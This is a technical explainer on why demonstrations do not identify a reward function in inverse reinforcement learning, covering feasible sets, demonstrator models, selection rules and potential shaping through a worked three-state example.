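# Why demonstrations do not determine a reward function: non-identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

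## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and what do unlimited demonstrations add?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer, from an agent's behaviour, which reward function the agent is pursuing. By contrast, in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes down a reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of that reward as possible. Two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and in that case, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, "no amount of expert demonstrations can distinguish them".

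### From reward to behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. Its environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The process also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to every transition. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

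Two functions connect rewards to good policies. The value V(s) is the largest discounted total of reward that an agent can expect when it starts in s. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that must take action a first and is free to do its best afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

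An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and a state is worth as much as its best action. This defines V in terms of itself, but exactly one V satisfies the definition. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning and economic literatures, explains why. If you put any guess for V into the right-hand side and take the result as the next guess, each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

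An action is optimal in s if no other action has a higher Q-value there. A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can earn the maximum return from its starting state and still take suboptimal actions in states it never enters. By their definition, such a policy is not optimal.

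### A three-state example

Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C. From each state, the agent can stay put or move to either of the others, and every action always succeeds. The reward depends only on the current state and is 0 in A, 0.2 in B and 1 in C, written R = (0, 0.2, 1). The discount factor is 0.9.

C pays best and nothing stops the agent from staying there, so a natural guess is that it should go to C and remain. On that guess V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × V(C), which gives V(C) = 10. From A the agent collects 0 and is in C one step later, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From B it collects 0.2 first, so V(B) = 9.2. To check the guess, compute every action-value from V = (9, 9.2, 10):

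| Current state | Q of moving to A | Q of moving to B | Q of moving to C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.10 | 8.28 | 9.00 | 9.0 |
| B | 8.30 | 8.48 | 9.20 | 9.2 |
| C | 9.10 | 9.28 | 10.00 | 10.0 |

Moving to C has the highest Q in every row, and that Q equals V, so the guess solves the Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is the optimal value function and the optimal policy is "always go to C".

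### The inverse problem, and why anyone wants the reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the environment but not the reward function R, and tries to infer R by watching an agent, the demonstrator, act. Skalse and Abate note that any method for doing this needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy arises from its reward, because behaviour alone does not show which reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

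Some uses of demonstrations do not require the true reward. An algorithm that only needs to copy the demonstrator where it already acts can learn which action goes with which state, without modeling goals. Even methods that infer a reward may not need to find the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how an expert trades off competing aims. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, but they note that it may never recover the expert's reward function.

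A policy learned from demonstrations can become useless when the environment changes. Suppose that in the three-state example somebody closes the way to C. The policy "always go to C" no longer helps an imitator, because it contains no information about the choice between A and B. Somebody who knows that R = (0, 0.2, 1) would know to go to B. Economists have worried about this problem, known as the Lucas critique, since the 1970s. Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules are best responses to their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules fails once a government changes those circumstances. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this as their reason for wanting to recover the specific reward the agent faces, rather than just any reward that fits.

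Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The tax has varied so little over time that it would be hard to predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other rates. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the estimated preferences, because a wrong set of preferences that fit the high-tax years equally well could give a different forecast.

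A second reason is to do better than the demonstrator. An agent that copies the demonstrator also copies its mistakes, but an agent that has the reward can look for a better policy. Sometimes the reward itself is what we want to know, as when a biologist studies what an animal is trying to achieve, or a machine is supposed to serve a person's preferences. Skalse and Abate focus mainly on learning preferences and motives, for which a reward that only reproduces the behaviour is not enough.

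### Where the problem came from

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a fixed rule for steering a system, and set out to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". A performance index is the cost that a controller minimises, so it corresponds to the reward with the sign reversed. Kalman did not assume that only one index would fit. He solved the problem for a narrow class: linear systems with a single control variable, linear control laws and quadratic costs.

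Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s and later built statistical methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, including a model Rust published in 1987. Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Russell (1998) posed it for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page extended abstract, and Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that it is ill-posed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. They called the existence of so many candidates "degeneracy" and handled it with a heuristic that favors rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

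The methods have since been applied at a much larger scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality. Better route recommendations do not establish that the fitted preferences are the travellers' own.

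### Three models of the demonstrator

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three links between reward and behaviour.

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. In the three-state example, it then goes to C every time. When several actions tie for the highest Q-value, an optimal demonstrator may choose among them with any probabilities.

People make mistakes, though, and an observer who assumes perfection has no way to account for a single one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator errs, but it errs less often when errors cost more. It picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its optimal value:

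π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

The constant β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 its choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach the optimal policy. With β = 1 in the three-state example, the demonstrator moves from any state to C with probability 0.53, to B with 0.26 and to A with 0.21. Its expected total discounted reward starting from A is about 5.2. A perfect imitator would also get 5.2, but an agent that recovered R and optimised it would outperform the demonstrator, getting 9.

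The third model, the entropy-regularised demonstrator, *wants* to be somewhat random. At every step it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus λH, where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions) and the temperature λ is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum again has an exponential form:

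π(a | s) = exp(Qλ(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Qλ(s, a′) / λ)

Here Qλ is a "soft" action-value, which satisfies the same Bellman equation as Q except that the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Qλ(s, a) / λ) instead of the largest action-value. As λ approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy. Many papers call this the maximum causal entropy model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

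The two noisy models are easy to confuse because their formulas differ only in which Q they use. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values the future as if it will act optimally from the next step on. An entropy-regularised one accounts for its own later randomness and treats it as a benefit. In the three-state example, the two policies coincide when β = 1/λ, because every state offers the same three moves and so the same future bonus. They differ if C becomes a dead end, where the agent can only stay. Optimal values do not change, since staying in C was already the best plan, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 in state A still moves to C with probability 0.53. An entropy-regularised one with λ = 1 now does so with probability only 0.23, because it gives up some reward to keep its options open.

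Skalse and Abate partly defend entropy regularisation as a model of human behaviour. A traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan. A preference for entropy roughly captures this aversion to plans in which a single mistake does a lot of damage. Rawat and Rust are less convinced, and say it is unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that each action carries an extra random payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent always takes the best action, but if the hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, its choices look to the observer exactly like those of an entropy-regularised demonstrator. The same choice probabilities therefore fit both an agent that values entropy and an agent that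 simply maximises a payoff the observer can only partly see.

Each of the three models fixes the demonstrator's rationality in advance. Whether an observer could infer both the rationality and the reward is a separate, harder question.

### What more data can and cannot do

An observer never sees a policy directly. What it sees is a record of states and actions, and from this it must first estimate the policy. Cao and colleagues keep this step apart from the inverse problem proper, and they give a very simple estimator for it, which is to count:

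π_N(a | s) = (times the demonstrator took a in s, up to step N) / (times it was in s, up to step N)

If the demonstrator visits s infinitely often, this fraction converges to π(a | s) with probability one. The same kind of counting recovers the transition probabilities. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator above moves to C with probability 0.53, and the standard error in estimating that probability is about 0.05 after a hundred visits to the state and about 0.005 after ten thousand.

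The condition about returning matters because an optimal demonstrator that starts in A goes to C and never leaves. However long the observer watches, the record contains one choice made in A and none made in B. To learn the whole policy, the observer needs demonstrations that start in each state. A noisy demonstrator avoids this problem if every state can be reached from every other, because it takes every action with positive probability and so keeps revisiting every state. Theoretical work on the inverse problem usually assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy.

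Once the policy is known, further demonstrations add no information about the reward. The reward affects the demonstrations only through the policy, so if two rewards produce the same policy, every possible set of demonstrations is as probable under one as under the other, and no statistical test can distinguish them. Ng and Russell found degeneracy even when the observer knows the entire policy, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause.

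Statisticians call this a question of identification rather than estimation. Rawat and Rust treat the model of the demonstrator as a function from rewards to policies and ask whether that function has an inverse. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. The feasible set is the set of all rewards consistent with the behaviour under a stated model of the demonstrator.

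In the three-state example, unlimited data from an optimal demonstrator shows only that it always goes to C. This behavior stays optimal if the reward of B changes from 0.2 to −0.2, although V changes from (9, 9.2, 10) to (9, 8.8, 10). But if the way to C is closed, an agent in A should move to B when B's reward is 0.2 and stay in A when it is −0.2.

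## Which reward functions explain the same optimal behaviour?

Many changes to the reward, such as lowering the reward of B, leave an optimal demonstrator's behaviour the same. Ng and Russell found the exact condition a reward must meet to make a given policy optimal. The condition is a list of linear inequalities, so the full set of rewards that meet it is easy to describe.

### Ng and Russell's condition

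The condition concerns rewards that depend only on the current state, and policies that take one definite action in each state. Write the rewards of the n states as a column R. Let P_π be the n × n matrix whose row for state s holds the probability of each next state when the agent follows π. Let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value of following π forever, V^π, is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

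V^π = R + γP_π V^π, and therefore V^π = (I − γP_π)^(−1) R

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent starting in s. Multiplying each state's reward by its visits and summing gives the value of s.

Now let the agent deviate once. In state s it takes action a, and afterwards it follows π again, which is worth R(s) + γ(P_a V^π)(s). If some deviation of this kind pays, π is not optimal. If none pays in any state, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation, and because that equation has only one solution, π is optimal. So π passes if R(s) + γ(P_π V^π)(s) is at least as large as R(s) + γ(P_a V^π)(s). R(s) stands on both sides and drops out, and then γ does too. Substituting the formula for V^π gives the theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability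 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate in this form:

π is optimal for R exactly when (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality must hold in every row, with one row per state. Multiplying by the inverse turns rewards into values, and P_π − P_a is how much the probability of each next state changes when the agent follows π instead of taking a.

In the three-state example, the demonstrator always goes to C, and γ is 0.9. The inverse then has these entries:

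| Starting state | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Discounted visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

So V^π(A) = R(A) + 9R(C), V^π(B) = R(B) + 9R(C) and V^π(C) = 10R(C). Going to C instead of A replaces V^π(A) with V^π(C), and the difference is R(C) − R(A). Going to C instead of B gives R(C) − R(B). With three states and two alternative actions in each there are six inequalities, but they repeat, and only two remain:

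R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B)

The condition does not compare A with B, so the true reward, (0, 0.2, 1), and the alternative (0.9, 0, 1) both satisfy it even though they rank A and B in opposite order.

### The shape of the feasible set

Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a flat boundary through the zero reward. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality, so it is convex, meaning that if two rewards fit the behaviour, every weighted average of them does too. For example, the midpoint of the two rewards above, (0.45, 0.1, 1), also sends the agent to C. Any positive multiple of a reward that fits also fits, so the set extends to infinity. Amin and Singh add a smallest and a largest allowed reward, which makes the set a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces.

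The zero reward and every other constant reward always belong to the set, because they turn every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. An agent that earns the same reward everywhere loses nothing by any action, so every policy is optimal for it. Every policy is therefore consistent with the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. If a demonstrator circles forever from A to B to C and back to A, the inequalities force all three rewards to be equal, so the behaviour is optimal only if the agent is indifferent between the three states.

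Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify problems by which rewards satisfy the inequalities and whether any satisfy them strictly. One of their cases is a policy that only the zero reward can explain. That case never arises, because every other constant reward fits whenever zero does. The closest example is the circling demonstrator, which only constant rewards explain. In another case, some non-constant rewards fit, but all of them produce ties. For example, a demonstrator that shuttles between A and C requires R(A) = R(C), which makes staying put just as good. An observer who estimates the transition probabilities from data cannot settle such a case with any finite sample, because the smallest error breaks the tie. "Always go to C" belongs to the case in which infinitely many rewards make the demonstrated policy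 strictly better than every alternative.

Convexity also follows from describing policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, and its return is proportional to the sum of rewards weighted by these shares. A reward is feasible if the demonstrator's return is at least as high as that of any other policy, which is again one linear inequality per alternative policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this description and considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. This removes the arbitrary scale and excludes the zero reward, but still allows a constant reward.

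When the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, there is even a recipe for writing down every member of the set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one for tasks of fixed length and credits Metelli and colleagues with an earlier explicit description. With discounting it reads:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − G(s, a), summed over s′

Any values V(s), combined with any gaps G(s, a) that are zero for the demonstrated action and at least zero for the others, give a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, and every such reward arises in this way. The terms in V are an instance of potential shaping. In the three-state example, there are nine unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. Describing them with V and G also takes nine numbers, three free values and six free gaps. Complete knowledge of an optimal policy therefore still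 leaves nine unknowns and only restricts the signs of the six gaps.

### Which differences matter?

Some of these rewards are behaviourally equivalent, which Amin and Singh define for state rewards as having the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales every value equally, so the optimal policies stay the same. Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises every value by c / (1 − γ), which also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. (If the agent could end the process and stop receiving c, adding it would matter, because the agent would gain by prolonging or shortening the process.) Amin and Singh prove that, for state rewards, scaling and adding a constant are the only changes that never affect optimal behaviour. When the reward may also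 depend on the action or the next state, there are others, including potential shaping.

Every reward except a constant one can therefore be put in a standard form by subtracting its smallest entry and then dividing by its range. The reward (5, 7, 15) becomes (0, 0.2, 1), so it describes the same incentives as the reward in the running example. The reward (0.9, 0, 1) is already in standard form and differs from (0, 0.2, 1), so it describes different incentives.

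Amin and Singh use the term representational unidentifiability for the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. It covers scale and constant shift, together with the constant reward, which explains any behaviour. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, so an algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent correctly would give the wrong answer for the one with preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a correct answer only when the true reward is not constant.

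The remaining problem is experimental unidentifiability, where different incentives lead to the same behaviour in the given environment. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square y may also give a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, and only behaviour in a different environment could distinguish them.

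In the standard form of the three-state example, one state has reward 0, one has reward 1 and the third lies between them, so there are six ways to order the states, ignoring ties. The observed policy rules out the four orderings in which C is not the best state. The remaining rewards are (0, b, 1) and (a, 0, 1), with a and b between 0 and 1. The demonstrations therefore show that C is the best state, but not how the other two are ordered or how much better C is than the second-best.

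### What happens where the demonstrator never goes?

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's action in every state. When the observer sees only a trajectory, Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent if some complete policy agrees with the recorded actions and is optimal for that reward. In states the demonstrator never visits, the policy can take any action that is optimal for the reward. The rewards in those states only have to be low enough that leaving the demonstrator's path is no better than staying on it.

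In the three-state example this makes no difference, because every state is one move away and the agent would have moved immediately to any state better than C. Suppose instead that B can only be reached from A, and that the observer sees the demonstrator start in C and stay there. Let R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1. Staying in C is worth 10, and leaving for B through A is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 × R(B), so staying is optimal as long as R(B) is at most 1.11. B can therefore have a higher reward than C without the demonstrator leaving, because the delay outweighs the gain. If the observer had also seen the demonstrator leave B for C, the limit would have been 1. R(B) has no lower limit in either case, and if no route led to B, a trajectory from C would set no upper limit either.

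Older definitions of the feasible set avoided this by imposing the demonstrator's policy in every state, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out. This is a problem when the data do not cover every state. An observer might look for rewards that fit whatever the demonstrator would have done in the unseen states, but *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that such a reward must make all actions in those states equally good. If nobody has seen the demonstrator in B in the original three-state example, moving to A, B and C must all be optimal there. Then all three states have the same value, and only constant rewards qualify. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead imposes the demonstrator's choices only in the states it reaches and leaves behaviour in the other states unconstrained.

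### How do algorithms choose one reward?

Most applications need a single reward function, so an algorithm has to add a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell choose the reward function with the highest score. To compute the score, they add up, over all states, the margin by which the demonstrated action's value exceeds the next-best action's, then subtract a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The user sets the constant λ, which is unrelated to the temperature of an entropy-regularised demonstrator. The penalty favours rewards that are small and mostly zero. Komanduru and Honorio describe the margin and the penalty as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution.

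In the three-state example the margin is the same in every state. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the rule maximises

3 × min(R(C) − R(A), R(C) − R(B)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|)

The answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Selected reward (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 1.5 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

Fischer, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of early methods, explains that the rule always returns zero once the penalty weight λ exceeds some threshold. He recommends setting λ just below that threshold to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Here that is (0, 0, 1), in which A and B tie. The demonstrator's reward could have been (0, 0.2, 1) or (0.9, 0, 1). The rule would have returned the same tie in either case, because its input would have been the same.

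For large problems, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and search only for the weights. The zero reward may then be the only one that fits exactly, so they allow violations of the inequalities and count each violation double. According to Fischer, they chose the factor of two heuristically. Choosing the features is also a way of selecting among rewards. If A and B have the same feature values, their fitted rewards will be equal, whatever the demonstrator does.

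Fischer also describes the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, which starts from the features along the demonstrator's paths. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, to avoid adding any preference beyond those counts. In a deterministic environment, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Under any finite reward, the fitted agent sometimes goes to A or B, so if the demonstrator always chooses C, the fit keeps improving as the gap between C's reward and the others grows. Limiting that gap requires something else, such as a penalty on squared rewards. Since the demonstrator never chooses A or B and the penalty applies equally to both, their rewards are again equal.

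In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Bayesian approach. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it on the demonstrator's actions. The output is a distribution, so it can express uncertainty that a single reward hides. Two rewards with the same policy make the data D equally probable, however, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where the prior put them:

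P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

Suppose the prior is uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator never errs. Seeing it go to C every time rules out the rewards in which C is not the best and changes nothing else. The remaining rewards average (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5), whose standard form is (0, 0, 1). The margin rule gave the same incentives. This agreement is not evidence that A and B have equal rewards, because both methods treated A and B alike before any observations. If the prior instead puts R(B) above R(A), the posterior will too, however many demonstrations the observer sees.

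Spreading probability evenly over rewards can also make some policies more probable than others before any observation, as Lazzati and Metelli show. Consider a state X where the agent can stay or leave for a state Y, and suppose Y offers two different ways to stay. Give each of the four actions an independent, uniformly distributed reward between −1 and 1. If γ is close to 1, staying in X is best only when its reward beats the rewards for both ways of staying in Y, which happens one time in three. Leaving X is therefore twice as probable as staying under this prior, only because Y offers more ways to stay. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make all deterministic policies equally likely. This is a reasonable convention when nothing else is known, but demonstrations cannot settle whether to spread probability evenly over rewards or over policies.

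### What is a selection rule good for?

A margin rule helps when the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment. A constant reward fits the demonstrations, but an agent trained on it could do anything. A reward with a positive margin in every state makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one, and it tolerates some error in the estimated environment. Komanduru and Honorio prove this tolerance for a related rule, which picks the smallest reward with a margin of at least one in every state. Let β be a margin that some reward can achieve in every state when its absolute values sum to one. If estimation error changes each coefficient in the inequalities by at most β/2, the selected reward still makes the demonstrated policy optimal in the true environment. In the three-state example β can be 1, so the guarantee holds for errors up to 0.5. The selected reward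 may still be far from the demonstrator's own, because the guarantee covers only the policy.

Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss if it is not. They propose choosing the policy whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in the set. In their work on reward centroids, they instead average over a bounded part of the set, because the worst case can make an agent too cautious and can be hard to compute. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is the best policy for the average reward. If somebody closes the way to C in the three-state example, the average reward (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) makes A and B tie. The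 tie is a fair summary of what the demonstrations revealed, but it gives the agent no reason to move from one state to the other.

A rule for choosing among reward functions can also reflect real knowledge about the task. If most states have no reward, it is sensible to prefer reward functions that are mostly zero. Amin and Singh tested how much this preference helps on 10 × 10 grids where one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the other 94 had none, so the preference was correct. They applied Ng and Russell's rule to 100 random arrangements of walls, observing the agent's complete policy each time, and tried ten values of the penalty λ. In every combination of walls and penalty, the estimated reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

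## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

An estimated reward function can give the wrong value everywhere and still have the same best policy as the true one. In a process that never ends, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. These are the only changes that always do so when rewards depend only on the state, but rewards that depend on the whole transition, R(s, a, s′), allow many more.

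### Potential shaping

An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Many bonuses change it, as in an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides about that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

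The safe bonuses come from a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds this term to the reward of every transition from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … for T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. As the path grows longer, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so every policy π gains or loses the same amount:

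V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

The action-values follow from the Bellman equation, with V(s′) − Φ(s′) as the new value of the next state:

Q′(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The proof does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same γ. It also covers policies that are not optimal. If a policy's value is 0.1 below that of the best policy, it is still 0.1 below after shaping. A constant shift is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. For example, with Φ = −10 in all three states, shaping adds −9 + 10 = 1 to every reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

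Now let Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0. The agent gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 when it enters B from another state, loses 3 when it leaves, and loses 0.3 for each step it stays. Together with the original rewards, the transitions pay:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| B | −2.8 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| C | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |

An agent that considered only the immediate reward would choose B in every state. But B is now worth 9.2 − 3 = 6.2, so moving there from A is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 8.28, as before. Moving to C is still worth 9. In B, the three action-values all fall by 3, from 8.30, 8.48 and 9.20 to 5.30, 5.48 and 6.20.

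If every step that ends in B instead earned a plain bonus of 2.7, with no penalty for leaving, staying in B would earn 2.9 a step, against 1 in C, so the best policy would be to go to B and remain there. Giving the bonus only when the agent comes from another state would not help. As in the bicycle problem, the agent could shuttle between C and B and collect the bonus on every second step, for a total of about 20.4 from C, compared with 10 for staying in C. Under potential shaping, the same round trip brings no net gain from the added reward, because the agent gains 2.7 on entering B and loses 3 one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.7.

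Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ equals the optimal value function. With Φ = (9, 9.2, 10), the new reward is −0.90 for moving to A, −0.72 for moving to B and 0 for moving to C. The full penalty for a mistake now comes immediately instead of later. The new reward depends only on the state the agent moves to, whereas the original depended only on the state it was in. The two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with a discount factor of 0.9, even though they look like different motives.

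### Why no other added term is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a term F(s, a, s′) does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then there are transition probabilities and a reward R for which optimising R + F gives a policy that is not optimal for R.

The theorem guarantees only that F does harm in some environment, for some reward. For example, lowering the reward of B from 0.2 to −0.2 is not potential shaping, yet the agent still goes to C. The change adds −0.4 to every transition out of B, whatever the destination. A shaping term can ignore the destination only if Φ is the same in all three states, and then it adds the same amount to transitions out of A and C too. The change does harm only if the way to C is closed.

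Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain the result by analogy with physics, where the work needed to lift an object against gravity depends on the heights at the start and end and not on the route. Suppose a term F adds the same discounted total along every infinite path from a state s, and call this total −Φ(s). Separating the first step from the rest gives

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), and therefore F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

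So a term F that adds the same total along every path from a given state must be potential shaping. Any other F adds more along one path than along another from the same state. If the agent can take either path and the original reward slightly favours the one with the smaller addition, adding F reverses the agent's choice. The plain bonus for B is an example. Starting from A, it adds 27 in total for an agent that goes to B and stays, and nothing for one that goes to C and stays.

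The original converse assumes that any transition might be possible, but a designer often knows that some are not, such as a jump from one side of a grid to the other. Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping remains the only safe additive term even when some transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent might have separate actions for any two states that it could reach next from the same state.

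Scaling a reward is consistent with the converse, which applies only to added terms chosen without knowing R. Doubling R, for example, adds R itself, so the added term depends on the reward.

Shaping thus sorts rewards into classes whose members are interchangeable in every environment with the same γ. Jenner and colleagues pick one member of each class by taking the reward whose squared values have the smallest weighted sum over all possible transitions. With equal weights, this reward in the three-state example is 0.57 for staying in C and −0.38 for staying in A. The rule is a convention that is useful for measuring distances between rewards, but it provides no evidence about which member of the class the demonstrator has.

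### Which further changes are harmless in one known environment?

The converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* holds "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually makes such an assumption because it knows the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged in that case.

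One of them is next-state redistribution. It changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average, so that for every state s and action a

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′), summed over s′

Suppose that moves in the three-state example succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent where it is. The average reward for trying to move from A to C is then 0 if both outcomes give a reward of 0. It is also 0 if success gives 1 and failure gives −4, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. Only the average enters the Bellman equation, so the action-values are the same in both cases. Conversely, the Q-function determines every average reward, because rearranging the Bellman equation gives the average as Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Redistributing reward among the outcomes of an action without changing their average is therefore the only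 change that leaves all action-values the same.

When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the original example, redistribution affects only transitions that never happen. The reward for choosing C and arriving in B can be any number. If rewards depend only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate note that the analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues considered only rewards of this kind, or rewards that depend on the state alone, and so did not capture this part of the ambiguity. Redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same, which matters when somebody uses the reward in a new environment.

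The largest class consists of the optimality-preserving transformations. A change from R₁ to R₂ belongs to it if some function Ψ of the state satisfies, for every s and a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁.

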